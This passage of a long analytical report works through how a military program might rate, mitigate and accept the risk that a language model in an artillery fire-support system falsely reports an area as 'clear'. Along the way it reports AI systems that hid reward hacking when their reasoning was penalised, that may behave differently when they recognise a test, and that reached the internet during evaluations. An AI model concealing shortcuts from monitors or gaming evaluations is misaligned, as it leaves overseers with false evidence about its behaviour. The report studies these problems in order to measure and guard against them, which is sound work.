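| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Neither column shows steady improvement. With only 20 runs, the rise from two to eight altered records could be chance, but the fall from 13 interferences to two is too large to be chance. The 95% interval for the interference rate is about 43% to 82% for Opus 4.6 and 3% to 30% for Opus 4.7.

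A new version can also improve in one respect and get worse in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports better results than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons, but worse results in conversations about influence operations and about tracking and surveillance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limit of its analysis that propensities may change suddenly with scale.

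A rate measured on one version of a model is at best a reason to look for the same disposition in the next version. A program that can't rerun its tests within the Pentagon's 30-day target has no measured rate for the model it is fielding.

### Counting what a model admits

Some dispositions are hard to observe directly, so testers may count a visible sign instead. For example, many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a model that is about to guess may write that it is guessing. These statements are easy to count, but Google has shown that the count can be very misleading.

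Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an analysis of a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts, or *reward hacking*, to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common.
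- The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that penalizing the reasoning caused the drop. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

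An analyst who counted the terms would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had probably grown. If the features of the solutions reliably indicate the number of hacks, the number of hacks per visible mention was about 3.2 times as high at the end of training as at the beginning (1.26 ÷ 0.39). Measuring this ratio once and correcting for it wouldn't be enough, since further training can change it.

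For the fires model, testers should count false answers on the screen, regardless of whether the model wrote in its reasoning that it was guessing. They can do this because they removed the position data and know that "clear" is unsupported. To count cases where a model reports checks it didn't make, they should compare its reports with a log of the tools it used. The reasoning may still help explain why the model gave a false answer. But if a program asked the developer to train away phrases like "I'll assume the area is empty", the model might stop writing them and still make the assumption.

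### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's August report argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is low. Its evidence includes tests of the models' behavior, experience with earlier models, and monitoring of their use inside the company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic argued, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

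Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication or redacted parts of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR kept its conclusions.

METR had already raised similar doubts in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which warned that conclusions about the models' propensities might be overconfident. In March, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive the tests of Claude Opus 4.6 were, because a model's awareness that it is being tested may weaken them. Anthropic has also become less certain. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic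 misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents.

These judgments concern catastrophes that would probably require a very capable model, so they don't transfer directly to one false word on a screen. The comparison is partly reassuring for the fires officer, because measuring a known disposition under a known trigger condition is much easier than ruling out any dangerous disposition. But METR's main reason for accepting a low risk doesn't apply here, because a model needs hardly any capability to answer "clear". The program has to rely on the evidence METR found weaker, about what the model tends to do and the safeguards around it.

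### Recorded tasks and real use

The program could make its tests more realistic by taking old queries from real missions, deleting some of the position reports, and asking the model the original questions. The wording, units and pace would then be authentic. OpenAI's comparison of replayed ChatGPT conversations with later use suggests that this approach can work reasonably well, despite one large error.

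A model can still recognize a test built from recorded material. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with tests in which researchers insert a transcript of earlier misbehavior into a model's context and see whether the model continues the misbehavior or flags it. The test is valid only if the model treats the inserted history as its own. A model that could tell the history was inserted might flag every planted case and none of its real ones. A fires query with no earlier conversation would largely avoid this problem, but an agent that works for hours on one task would not.

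Sampling from real use removes the artificial setting. The invented fleet encounters about 190 cases of missing data a week. Ordinary code can find most of them by checking the age of the newest report, then count how often the model answered "clear". It would find about six false clearances a week at a rate of 3% and about 58 at 30%, so a large error in the test result would be obvious within days.

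To avoid putting troops at risk while it collects data, the program could first run the model alongside the existing procedure, with nobody acting on the model's answers. Officers in such a trial might ask fewer urgent questions than officers under fire, so the program should keep measuring the rate after the system enters service.

The count also depends on finding the relevant cases. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents in which its models had reached the internet during cybersecurity evaluations, and found three. A fourth was in a set of transcripts the search had missed. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used a simple scan to select 9.2 million, and had Claude review those. It found no further incidents of similar severity. In the fires officer's system, the cases most likely to be missed would be those where a faulty feed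 puts a new time stamp on an old position. The age check would treat the data as current, so the program would leave these cases out of both the count of false clearances and the total.

### A rate for a defined operating domain

Zhao's argument for giving a language model a failure probability applied only to specified users and conditions. The operational design domain that Khlaaf recommends would set such conditions. It also helps analysts consider how the system might leave them and what could happen then.

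Applied to the fires officer's system, this means that the hazard record should never contain "3%" by itself. An invented entry might limit the figure like this:

| Condition | Where the measured rate applies |
|---|---|
| Model | One named version, with fixed instructions and settings |
| Question | The standard question, sent by a button on the map |
| Data gap | A silent radio or a report more than 30 minutes old, but not a corrupted report |
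| Mission | Planned strikes with at least ten minutes to decide |
| Session | A new session for every query |
| Equipment | The radios and data feeds used in the tests |

The program has no measured rate outside these conditions. The cautious choice is to return to the joint handbook's default and assume that the model answers "clear" every time data are missing. An urgent strike or a new type of radio would then count as a High risk until the model was tested with it, which gives the program a reason to run that test soon.

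A domain is only useful if something enforces it. The button enforces the wording, and software can block answers when the model version has changed. It is harder to stop an officer who has nothing else available from using the system for an urgent strike. Each condition also makes the system less useful, and a commander may reasonably ask why the Army bought a language model if officers can ask it only one question.

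A more basic problem is that the model may recognize a test, because no list of conditions can make a test the same as service. Even if the program matches the wording, data and equipment, every measurement inside the domain may be wrong in the same direction if the model responds to some remaining sign of a test. Only checking the rate in real use protects directly against this.

### A rate ten times higher in service

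Suppose the testers measured 3%, but officers in the field phrase their questions differently and the true rate is 30%. The other figures in the example stay the same.

| Exposure | Expected fatal mishaps at 3% | Level and risk | Expected fatal mishaps at 30% | Level and risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One query | 0.0000003 | Improbable, Medium | 0.000003 | Remote, Serious |
| One system for one year | 0.003 | Occasional, High | 0.03 | Probable, High |
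| One system for its ten-year life | 0.03 | Probable, High | 0.3 | Frequent, High |
| All 100 systems for ten years | 3 | Frequent, High | 30 | Frequent, High |

The fleet would have one fatal strike every four months instead of one about every 40 months. Yet the risk level is High in every row except the first, so an official who saw only that level would not learn that expected deaths had risen from three to 30.

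The other figures might not stay the same. The fleet would give 3,000 false clearances a year instead of 300, and officers who kept seeing errors would probably check more carefully or stop using the system. Either response would reduce the number of deaths. A smaller discrepancy could be more dangerous, because the extra false clearances might be too few to make anyone suspicious.

A tenfold error matters more to the risk rating when the model does well in tests. If a retrained model had a measured rate of 0.05% but a true rate of 0.5%, the program would rate the risk over one system's life as Serious when it was High. An official without the authority to accept a High risk would then have accepted it.

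The program could allow for this by adding a margin. With a tenfold margin, rating the mishap Remote over a system's life would take about 30,000 clean cases instead of 3,000. Nobody has established how large the margin should be. A tenfold margin would cover most of the errors in OpenAI's comparison, but not the largest.

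## Rating likelihood by judgment or by counting safeguards

A safety margin is useful only if a program has a measured rate to apply it to. But analysts have to rate hazards early in the design, often before anybody has tested the model. If they have no frequency data, they choose the probability level whose verbal description fits best.

### Two analysts and one hazard

Suppose a program's only evidence about the fires model is one demonstration. The model answered "clear" twice without data, and nobody counted how many of the queries lacked data. A retired gunner and a software tester must each rate the likelihood of a fatal strike over the life of one system.

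The gunner thinks about what happens after a bad report. Most target areas contain no friendly troops, officers usually ask questions before they fire, and the gunner has never heard of a death that began with a false clearance. The closest description is Improbable, "so unlikely that one may assume it will not happen", which makes the risk Medium (1E).

The tester thinks about ten years of use. Radios go silent every day, the model gave two false answers in one afternoon, and tired officers believe what their screens show. The closest description is "likely to occur sometime", which is Occasional, so the risk is High (1C).

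The analysts' ratings are two probability levels apart, and only the tester's rating requires the users' representative to concur before an official accepts the risk. Neither analyst used arithmetic to reach a rating. The example's usual figures, which neither of them knows, best fit the description of Remote, the level between their two ratings.

A reviewer could challenge the gunner's rating, because Improbable generally means less than one in a million and one person's memory can't support that. If the gunner changed the rating to Remote, the risk would be Serious and the analysts would still disagree. The reviewer may not know why they disagree, because the Department of Defense's minimum contents for the hazard tracking system don't include the reasons for a rating.

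### OpenAI's hazard analysis of Codex

OpenAI's analysis of Codex, an early model that wrote code, is the main published case in which people rated a language model's disposition on this scale. A version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. The analysis is now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI has long since moved on to other models.

The first version, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), discussed hazards in prose without rating them. It also described an experiment on whether Codex wrote worse code when the prompt already contained mistakes. The researchers wrote a subtly buggy solution to each of 30 programming problems, with errors such as a single mistyped character. They then gave Codex 158 problems, each preceded by three correct solutions to other problems, three buggy ones or none.

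Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with the size of the model. An instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. Because Codex did better after correct examples, the researchers concluded that it could write better code than it was producing. They called a model misaligned if it could produce what the user wanted, could tell what that was, and still produced something else. In this report's terms, Codex's tendency to write worse code is a disposition, and the buggy examples are its trigger condition.

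Chen and colleagues considered another explanation, that the buggy prompts were unusual enough to confuse the model. They thought this probably mattered little, because the training data contained plenty of poor code. They expected the behavior to become more dangerous in more capable models, but thought it "unlikely to cause significant harm in current models".

Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) published the ratings a year later in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*. They used the probability levels in MIL-STD-882E, which range from Frequent to Improbable. They kept four severity categories but rewrote the definitions, because they considered the usual definitions insufficient for the new safety issues language models raise.

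| Severity category | Main harms that OpenAI added |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | "Direct harm" and the loss of a system |
| Critical (2) | Incitement, manipulation, radicalization or discrimination that may put several people in hospital; a consequential error that affects many people |
| Major (3) | A consequential error that affects a few people |
| Minor (4) | A consequential error with no long-term harm |

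The new definitions have no dollar thresholds and, unlike the military table, let an analyst rate an error of judgment even if nobody dies and nothing breaks. But they overlap. "Direct harm" includes emotional injury, so on a literal reading an abusive message that upset one person could be Catastrophic, even though a short-lived injury is only Minor.

The analysis listed alignment as a source of hazards in its own right, alongside applications, system design, law, security, and economic and environmental effects. Alignment here meant how far the model's behavior matched the user's intentions. Three sample entries show how the ratings worked:

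| Hazard | Source | Before controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex produces buggy code when the prompt contains bugs | Alignment | 2B | 2C |
| Codex writes code that encodes bias | Application | 2B | 2C |
| State actors or others use Codex to build safety-critical systems such as weapons | Application | 1E | 3E |

In the entry on bugs, a programmer using Copilot to improve existing code triggers the hazard by entering a prompt that contains a bug. Copilot adds more defects, and the resulting code may compromise its users' security and privacy. The proposed controls are tools that check code for faults, training to block malicious suggestions, and documentation of the model's limits. Testers would verify the controls' effect by red teaming (deliberately trying to make the model misbehave) and human evaluation.

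In OpenAI's scheme, a rating of 2B meant "Unacceptable; stop operations and rectify immediately", while 2C, one likelihood level lower, meant the risk was undesirable and upper management would decide what to do. The military standard is less strict about 2B, which it classes as a High risk that an official of sufficient rank may still accept.

### The evidence behind 2B and 2C

The 2021 experiment supports part of the 2B rating, because it showed that the behavior occurred and depended on the prompt. But the probability of harm also depends on how often programmers enter buggy code, how often they miss the new bugs, and how often a missed bug hurts anyone. Neither paper estimates these frequencies, so they don't justify choosing Probable instead of Occasional or Frequent.

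There is less evidence for 2C. The 2022 paper reports no test of Codex before and after the controls. Khlaaf and colleagues conceded that it was not always possible to get quantitative data, and that how far each control would reduce a rating was "still an open question". They still expected the controls to help with even the highest risks, which may well be right but doesn't justify a particular letter. They did present the table as a simplified illustration.

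The 2B rating is also hard to reconcile with the earlier judgment that such behavior was unlikely to cause significant harm. The same disposition went from a future problem to a reason to stop operations without any new experiment on it. The gunner and the tester could have disagreed in the same way.

The weapons entry had better support for its probability level. The 2022 team had first evaluated Codex's capabilities and found that it could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks, so it could hardly help anyone build a missile. That is evidence about a capability, and current models can do far more. The change to 3E is odd, however, because the controls included a limit on how many requests a user could make, which might make a weapon harder to build but wouldn't make its victims' deaths less severe.

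The scheme seems to have been reused in only one publication, Khlaaf's 2023 paper for Trail of Bits. That paper rates the hazard of biased text as Critical and Occasional, and defines Occasional as between one in 1,000 and one in ten. The military appendix splits that range into two levels, Occasional and Probable, so the same hazard could be rated 2C or 2B there. Khlaaf's paper says that determining a likelihood is outside its scope.

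### Counting the remaining safeguards

An analyst can count the safeguards that remain between a software defect and a mishap instead of estimating the mishap's likelihood. Table B-I, in the standard's appendix on software, gives example criteria. If a defect could contribute to a Catastrophic or Critical mishap, the risk is High when no independent, functioning interlock remains. It is Serious when one interlock or human action remains, Medium with two and Low with three.

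The criteria apply to design or implementation defects that occur in normal or "credible off-nominal" operations or tests. A silent radio is a credible departure from normal, and training is part of a model's design, so it seems fair to apply them to the false "clear". A contractor could object that a trained tendency is not a defect, but that would be hard to argue if the specification required the system to announce missing data.

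The table below compares this count with the risk matrix for one fires system over its ten-year life. It assumes that all the safeguards fail independently, and that the age check and the separate confirmation system each miss 1% of the errors that reach them, which is also an invented figure.

| Independent safeguards | What stands in the way of a false "clear" | Risk by counting | Expected fatal mishaps | Risk by the matrix |
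|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing: the officer has only the model's screen and trusts it | High | 0.3 | High (1A) |
| One | The officer checks with a liaison and misses 10% of errors | Serious | 0.03 | High (1B) |
| Two | Ordinary code also blocks "clear" when reports are too old | Medium | 0.0003 | Serious (1D) |
| Three | A separate system must also confirm that the area is empty | Low | 0.000003 | Serious (1D) |

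Counting gives a lower risk than the matrix in every row except the first. In the last row it gives Low, a rating the matrix never allows for a hazard that could kill someone. A program therefore has a reason to prefer counting, but at risk acceptance the binding text requires the codes from the matrix and the criteria for incomplete software tasks, unless the program has formal approval for an alternative.

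The count also doesn't reflect how well each safeguard works, so an officer who misses half of all errors counts as much as one who misses one in 1,000. Like the software criticality index, the count leaves out how often the model shows the behavior.

Ignoring the behavior rate helps when a model behaves well only if it recognizes a test, because its measured rate will be too low but the number of safeguards stays the same. An official can also verify the count by asking to see each safeguard, switching off the model's part in it, and checking that it still works. The standard specifies "functioning" safeguards, so an age check that officers have disabled does not count.

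### What is wrong with risk matrices

Both the gunner's 1E and the tester's 1C go into a risk matrix, and matrices have problems even when everyone agrees on the inputs. The best-known criticism is Tony Cox's 2008 article "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?" Julian Talbot (2018) summarizes its main objections: a matrix can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, can give the same rating to very different risks, and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

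*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells an example from Cox that uses revision C of the standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably happen often enough to be rated Frequent. The first leak is a Medium risk because an ounce of fuel is a Negligible spill. The second is a High risk because ten pounds is Marginal or even Critical.

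But five ounces an hour is 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, so the leak with the lower rating spills more than five times as much fuel. Revision E doesn't fix this, because with the same severity categories, the small, constant leak would still be rated Medium and the weekly one would be rated Serious or High.

Cox's harshest claim is that a matrix can be worse than choosing at random. According to the blog Eight to Late (2009), this can happen when probability falls as impact rises. Suppose, for example, that probability and severity each run from 0 to 1 and add up to 0.75 for every hazard, and that the matrix has two rows and two columns, divided at 0.5. A hazard with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is in the lowest cell, and its risk is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. A hazard with a probability of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 gets a higher rating, although its risk is only 0.035. In this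 setup, every comparison between a hazard in the lowest cell and one outside it is wrong, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

A language model's errors may well follow this pattern, with many trivial mistakes and a few fatal ones. If so, a program that used the matrix to decide which dispositions to fix first could spend its money badly.

A large improvement can also leave the matrix's risk rating unchanged. If a developer reduced the fires model's behavior rate from 30% to 0.1%, the risk over one system's life would still be rated High.

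Defenders of the matrix acknowledge these limits. Julian Talbot accepts that matrices can mislead when their users are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, who studied infections from blood transfusions, consider them useful for prompting discussion and for telling high risks from low ones. This would help with the fires officer's system, because even a crude matrix would show that a false "clear" about a target area needs more attention than a false answer about the soup.

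An unbiased expert who followed the categories correctly would make the same error in the fuel example, so blaming the users doesn't explain it. A better defense of the matrix is that the Defense Department uses it mainly to decide who must accept a risk, not to rank risks precisely. But the larger leak would still go to a more junior official than the smaller one.

### Structured expert estimates

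The gunner and the tester could rate likelihood better by estimating numbers instead of choosing descriptions. In a structured estimate, an organizer breaks the question into parts, asks each expert for a separate answer and a range, and lets them discuss their reasons and revise their answers before combining the results. The organizer may also ask questions with known answers to check whose ranges are reliable. For the fires model, these questions could be about the measured behavior rates of earlier models.

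Suppose both analysts accept that one system meets 1,000 cases of missing data in its life, but disagree about the rest.

| Quantity | Gunner | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers "clear" without data | 1% | 5% |
| The officer misses the error | 5% | 20% |
| A missed error kills someone | 0.1% | 1% |
| Expected fatal mishaps over one system's life | 0.0005 | 0.1 |
| Probability level and risk | Remote, Serious | Frequent, High |

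By picking words, the gunner and the tester both understated how likely they believed the event to be. The gunner chose Improbable and the tester chose Occasional, but their own figures correspond to Remote and Frequent, respectively.

The analysts' results differ by a factor of 200 because their estimates differ fivefold for the model, fourfold for the officer and tenfold for the chance of harm. A test with 500 cases of missing data would produce about five false clearances if the gunner is right about the model and about 25 if the tester is. That would settle most of their disagreement about the model, but their results would still differ about fortyfold. For the other two estimates, the program would do better to consult people who know how officers work and where troops go when their radios fail.

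Experts can all be wrong in the same direction, especially about a new model that none of them has used. No one seems to have published a trial of structured expert estimates of a language model's disposition in a military system, so the accuracy of such estimates in this setting is unknown. They are a reasonable stopgap for quantities that nobody can measure yet, but they don't justify skipping a test that would take an afternoon.

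### Strategies that need no probability

Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, suggest giving up on probabilities where they are out of reach. Conventional analysis calculates total risk as

*R* = Σ *f*ᵢ*c*ᵢ

where *fᵢ* is how often event *i* happens in a year and *cᵢ* is how much harm it does each time. This works if somebody can list the events and the main difficulty is estimating their frequencies. Gutfraind and Bier argue that language-model systems are too new and complex for such a list, particularly when adversaries adapt to the defenses.

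Instead, they draw on a catalog of more than 100 strategies from fields such as nuclear engineering, aviation and medicine. They divide the strategies into five groups, which would look something like this for the fires officer's system:

- *Structural:* the system shows "no current data" by default, so a fault leaves it in a safe state.
- *Reactive:* software raises an alarm when the share of "clear" answers suddenly rises.
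- *Formal:* analysts work through what could follow from a silent radio, without attaching numbers.
- *Adversarial:* designers assume that an enemy will try to jam or fake the position reports.
- *Multi-stage:* the program fields a few systems first and learns from them before it buys the rest.

The catalog also includes the checkride, an aviation practice in which an experienced colleague evaluates each new operator. A program could evaluate each new version of the model the same way.

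Some evidence suggests that such a list is useful. In a study that Gutfraind and Bier cite, a team used the catalog to reduce invented answers from a language-model system that looked up documents. The team judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, and had already considered or used another 31%. These figures come from one project and reflect the team's ratings of the strategies, not how much the strategies reduced errors.

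Adding safeguards doesn't always make a system safer. Gutfraind and Bier also warn that overlapping safety systems add cost and complexity and can create new ways to fail, as happened in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. For example, if a faulty clock made the age check block every "clear", officers might switch the check off and leave it off.

Their case against probabilities is stronger for tendencies that nobody has listed than for false "clear" results, which testers can count. They themselves expect risk managers to shift toward probabilities as data accumulate. The strategies also don't produce a risk level, so a program that used only them would have no risk assessment code to give the official who must accept the risk.

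### What an official can learn from each method

Suppose the official has to choose between the honest and the dishonest model before anybody has measured their behavior rates.

| Method | Could it distinguish the two models? | What the official can check |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal description | Only if the analyst suspects the difference | Little, unless the analyst recorded the reasons |
| Count of safeguards | No | Whether each safeguard exists, works and is independent |
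| Structured estimate | Yes, if the experts know something about the models | Each assumption, and later each estimate against test results |
| Non-probabilistic strategies | Probably not | Whether the program carried out each strategy |

The structured estimate is the most informative about the disposition because it lists the behavior rate separately. The official can see how much of the risk depends on that rate, and testers can later replace the guess with a measurement. A verbal rating combines judgments about the model, the officer and the battlefield into one letter, so nobody can tell afterward which of the three worried the analyst.

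The official should still ask for the number of safeguards, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the model. If there are three good safeguards, an error in the estimated behavior rate might lead to few deaths. If there are none, any behavior rate of 0.01% or more makes the risk High over one system's life, and the program would need about 30,000 trigger cases without the behavior to show that the rate is lower.

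## Reducing the risk, checking the reduction and accepting what remains

The number of safeguards matters to the official, and so does their kind. The Department of Defense lists five kinds of mitigation in order of decreasing effectiveness. A program should move down the list only when the better kinds aren't feasible or don't reduce the risk enough. In the fires officer's system, they might look like this:

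| Kind of mitigation, most effective first | Counterpart in the example |
|---|---|
| Choose a design that eliminates the hazard | No language model and no "clear": the screen lists each unit's last position and its age |
| Alter the design to reduce the risk | Retrain the model to report gaps, or buy one that already does |
| Add an engineered feature | Ordinary code blocks "clear" when the newest report is too old |
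| Add a warning device | A red banner shows the age of the newest report |
| Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | The officer must call the neighboring unit before firing |

The design in the first row eliminates the hazard because it never shows an area as "clear". Removing the model alone would not, because ordinary code with a bug could also show "clear" without data. Under the first-row design, the officer would have to judge from the list whether an area is clear, and might assume that a unit missing from the list is not in the area. That would be a new hazard with its own entry in the log.

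### Instructions to the model

A developer could also add an instruction telling the model never to answer "clear" without current data. This takes almost no effort and may help. A contractor might even call it a design alteration, since the department's definition of software includes data as well as code.

In practice, the instruction works more like a procedure. It depends on the model to follow it, as a checklist depends on the officer, and the model is the component that gives the false answer. When OpenAI's researchers told Codex to write correct code despite the buggy examples in its prompt, this helped only a little. The age check works whether or not the model follows instructions, and engineers can analyze it fully.

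Retraining is harder to rank. It formally counts as a design alteration, which places it above the age check. That order makes sense for hardware, where a smaller battery holds less energy in every radio and an inspector can confirm it with a meter. Retraining changes how often the model does something, nobody can read the size of the change from the weights, and the next version may undo it. Programs don't have to choose by the order of preference alone, because they must also estimate and record how much each option would reduce the risk. For a language model, it seems wiser to rely on the age check first and use retraining as a supplement.

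### A hundredfold improvement

Suppose that retraining cuts the behavior rate from 3% to 0.03%. Over one system's ten-year life, the probability chain gives

100,000 queries × 0.01 × 0.0003 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0003 expected fatal mishaps

Before retraining, the result was 0.03. Retraining lowers the probability level from Probable to Remote, the code from 1B to 1D, and the risk from High to Serious. The next table compares retraining with other options. It is based on the earlier assumption that the age check misses 1% of the false answers that reach it, and on a new assumption that a banner would halve the share of errors the officer misses.

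| Mitigation | Expected fatal mishaps, one system for life | Level and risk | Expected fatal mishaps, whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | Probable, High | 3 |
| Banner | 0.015 | Probable, High | 1.5 |
| Retraining | 0.0003 | Remote, Serious | 0.03 |
| Age check | 0.0003 | Remote, Serious | 0.03 |
| Retraining and age check | 0.000003 | Remote, Serious | 0.0003 |

Retraining and the age check reduce the risk equally, so the choice between them depends on which figure the program can support with evidence. Neither alone is enough if the program rates the whole fleet, because 0.03 still falls in the Probable level and the risk is still High.

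The last row is also optimistic because it assumes that the model and the check fail independently. Suppose that in 1% of data gaps, a faulty feed puts a new time stamp on an old report, so neither the model nor the check could detect the error. A system would encounter ten such cases in its life. If the model answered "clear" in all of them, the expected number of fatal mishaps would be 0.01, which is Probable again. Retraining the model would not help, so the program would have to fix the feed.

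### Whether retraining could ever justify "Eliminated"

The rule against using doctrine, training, warnings or protective equipment to reach level F makes sense because these measures act on people and don't remove the hazard. An officer trained to watch for stale data still uses a screen that can show a false "clear", and may forget the training during a night shift.

The rule is about training people, so it doesn't literally cover retraining a model. But level F also requires that the mishap be "incapable" of occurring, and retraining can't meet that requirement. The model must still be able to print "clear", because officers need the word when an area is empty. When data are missing, retraining only makes the model less likely to print it, and even if the model passes every test, the results can only put an upper limit above zero on that likelihood.

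A mathematical proof that covered every possible input might change this, but nobody can currently produce one for a large language model's behavior. Even such a proof would eliminate only one causal factor and leave the others, such as the faulty feed. To reach level F, a program should change what the screen can display.

### Verifying a change in behavior

For each mitigation, the program must verify that it is in place and validate that it works. The two are easy to tell apart for the age check. An engineer inspects the released software to confirm the check is there. Testers then replace the model with a few lines of code that always answer "clear", cut off the position data, and see whether any of those answers get through. They can repeat this thousands of times a day, and the result doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

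With retraining, the first step only confirms that the fielded version is the retrained one. Everything else depends on behavioral evidence, and the program should decide in advance what counts as a pass.

Requiring zero false clearances in testing can reject a model that is good enough. For the mishap to be Remote over a system's life, the behavior rate has to be below 0.1%, and showing that takes about 3,000 cases without a false clearance. A model with a true rate of 0.03% has only a 41% chance of passing that test (e^(−0.9)). The program could instead run 10,000 cases and allow up to four false clearances. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would then average ten and pass only about 3% of the time, while a model at 0.03% would average three and pass about 82% of the time.

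Besides a good pass mark, the program needs test cases that the developer hasn't seen. It should also test queries with complete data, because a model trained to admit ignorance may start to claim it even when it has the data it needs. If officers see "no current data" all day, they will find ways around the system or fire support will come late. The standard's foreword has a related warning that a measure designed for one discipline can create hazards in another.

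The final evidence comes from service. If the retraining worked, the fleet should produce about three false clearances a year instead of 300. The program office would notice a failure within days, as long as it counts the model's answers before the age check blocks them.

### Who may accept the risk

The standard does not name the officials who accept risk. It refers to DoDI 5000.02, the department's main acquisition instruction, which the department rewrote in 2020, moving the engineering rules into DoDI 5000.88. The long-standing assignment is as follows:

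| Risk | Who accepts it | Must the users' representative concur? |
|---|---|---|
| High | The service's acquisition executive, usually an assistant secretary | Yes |
| Serious | The program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs | Yes |
| Medium or Low | The program manager | No, but the representative takes part |

The representative's rank must be equivalent to that of the official who accepts the risk, so a program manager can't satisfy the rule with a junior artillery officer's signature.

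In November 2025, the department announced that portfolio acquisition executives would replace program executive officers, with more authority to trade cost, schedule and performance against each other. They would presumably take over the acceptance of Serious risks. It is less clear whether the reforms of 2025 and 2026 changed anything else about risk acceptance, so a program should check its own service's policy for the current authority before asking for a signature. The new executives also have more reason to hurry. Kane and Chaudhry describe a presidential memorandum of June 2026 that required the deployment of new models within a month. The memorandum also made assurance, meaning work to ensure that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, but it named no office to do that work and directed no money to it.

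Retraining the fires model would therefore move the decision down one rank. But retraining wouldn't remove the separate High rating for an index 1 model whose weights nobody can analyze, so the acquisition executive would still have to sign if the model were used in that role.

### What the official needs to know

An official who sees only "1D, Serious" can't tell whether the rating comes from 10,000 tests or from a retired gunner's intuition. The department requires the program to hand over the system configuration and the documents behind the decision, for the government to keep through the system's life. For the fires officer's system, an invented summary might contain the following:

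| The official's question | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| What could happen? | A strike kills friendly troops after a false "clear" |
| How many times? | About 0.0003 per system over ten years, or 0.03 across 100 systems |
| What is the evidence? | Two false clearances in 10,000 new cases, so the behavior rate is probably below 0.063% |
| What would make the rating wrong? | A behavior rate above 0.1% in service, perhaps because the model recognized the tests |
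| What did nobody examine? | The weights and the training data |
| What else stands in the way? | The officer, who misses 10% of errors; the age check is not yet installed |
| What did the program reject? | A screen without the word "clear", because officers found it too slow |
| When does this acceptance lapse? | With a new model, a new type of radio, use for urgent strikes, or five false clearances in three months |

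The row on rejected options may be the most useful. An official who learns that the program rejected a safer design for the sake of speed can ask how much speed it gained. The official would probably also ask about the age check, because a program that leaves out an easy and effective safeguard should explain why.

A program can also ask for acceptance in stages. The department allows a separate *event risk*, which covers one configuration during one event, such as a test or a first fielding. The risk of a trial in which the model runs but nobody acts on its answers would be easy to accept, and the trial would provide service data for the harder decision of whether to let people act on them.

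### When the model changes

After a system is fielded, the program office has to consider changes to hardware, software, users and missions. The people who manage risk must learn of these changes, for example by taking part in configuration control, the process for approving every change to a system. A new version of the fires model is such a change, even if the screen looks the same and the developer calls it a minor update.

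The binding text requires a new acceptance when somebody discovers a new hazard or determines that a known risk is higher. A contractor could argue that an update requires no new acceptance until a test shows a higher rate, which rewards a program for not testing. It is safer to discard the measured rate after each update and assume the default probability of 1 until new tests are complete. With the age check in place, one system would then have 0.01 expected fatal mishaps over its life, so the risk would go back from Serious to High with every release.

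Anthropic updated Claude Opus five times between November 2025 and September 2026, from version 4.5 to 5.5 (by way of 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5), or about once every two months. The Pentagon has turned away from Anthropic, but its other suppliers also release new versions every few months. A fires system that took an update every two months would need six new assessments a year and about 60 in its life. A developer that hosts the model may also adjust it without changing the version number, unless the contract forbids this.

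The testing is manageable. At 30 seconds per answer, one person could check 10,000 answers in about two weeks, and the Pentagon's target allows 30 days. It is harder to imagine a senior official and a users' representative of equal rank giving the remaining risk proper attention every two months for ten years. Kane and Chaudhry argue that constantly changing models have made "test now, deploy forever" obsolete, but signing a form 60 times without that attention would be a poor replacement.

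The program could skip most updates and field one version a year, though this conflicts with the 30-day target. Or it could build the system so that the accepted rating doesn't depend on the model. Suppose that a separate confirmation system stands behind the age check and also misses 1% of errors. Even a model that always answered "clear" would then cause

1,000 cases of missing data × 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 expected fatal mishaps

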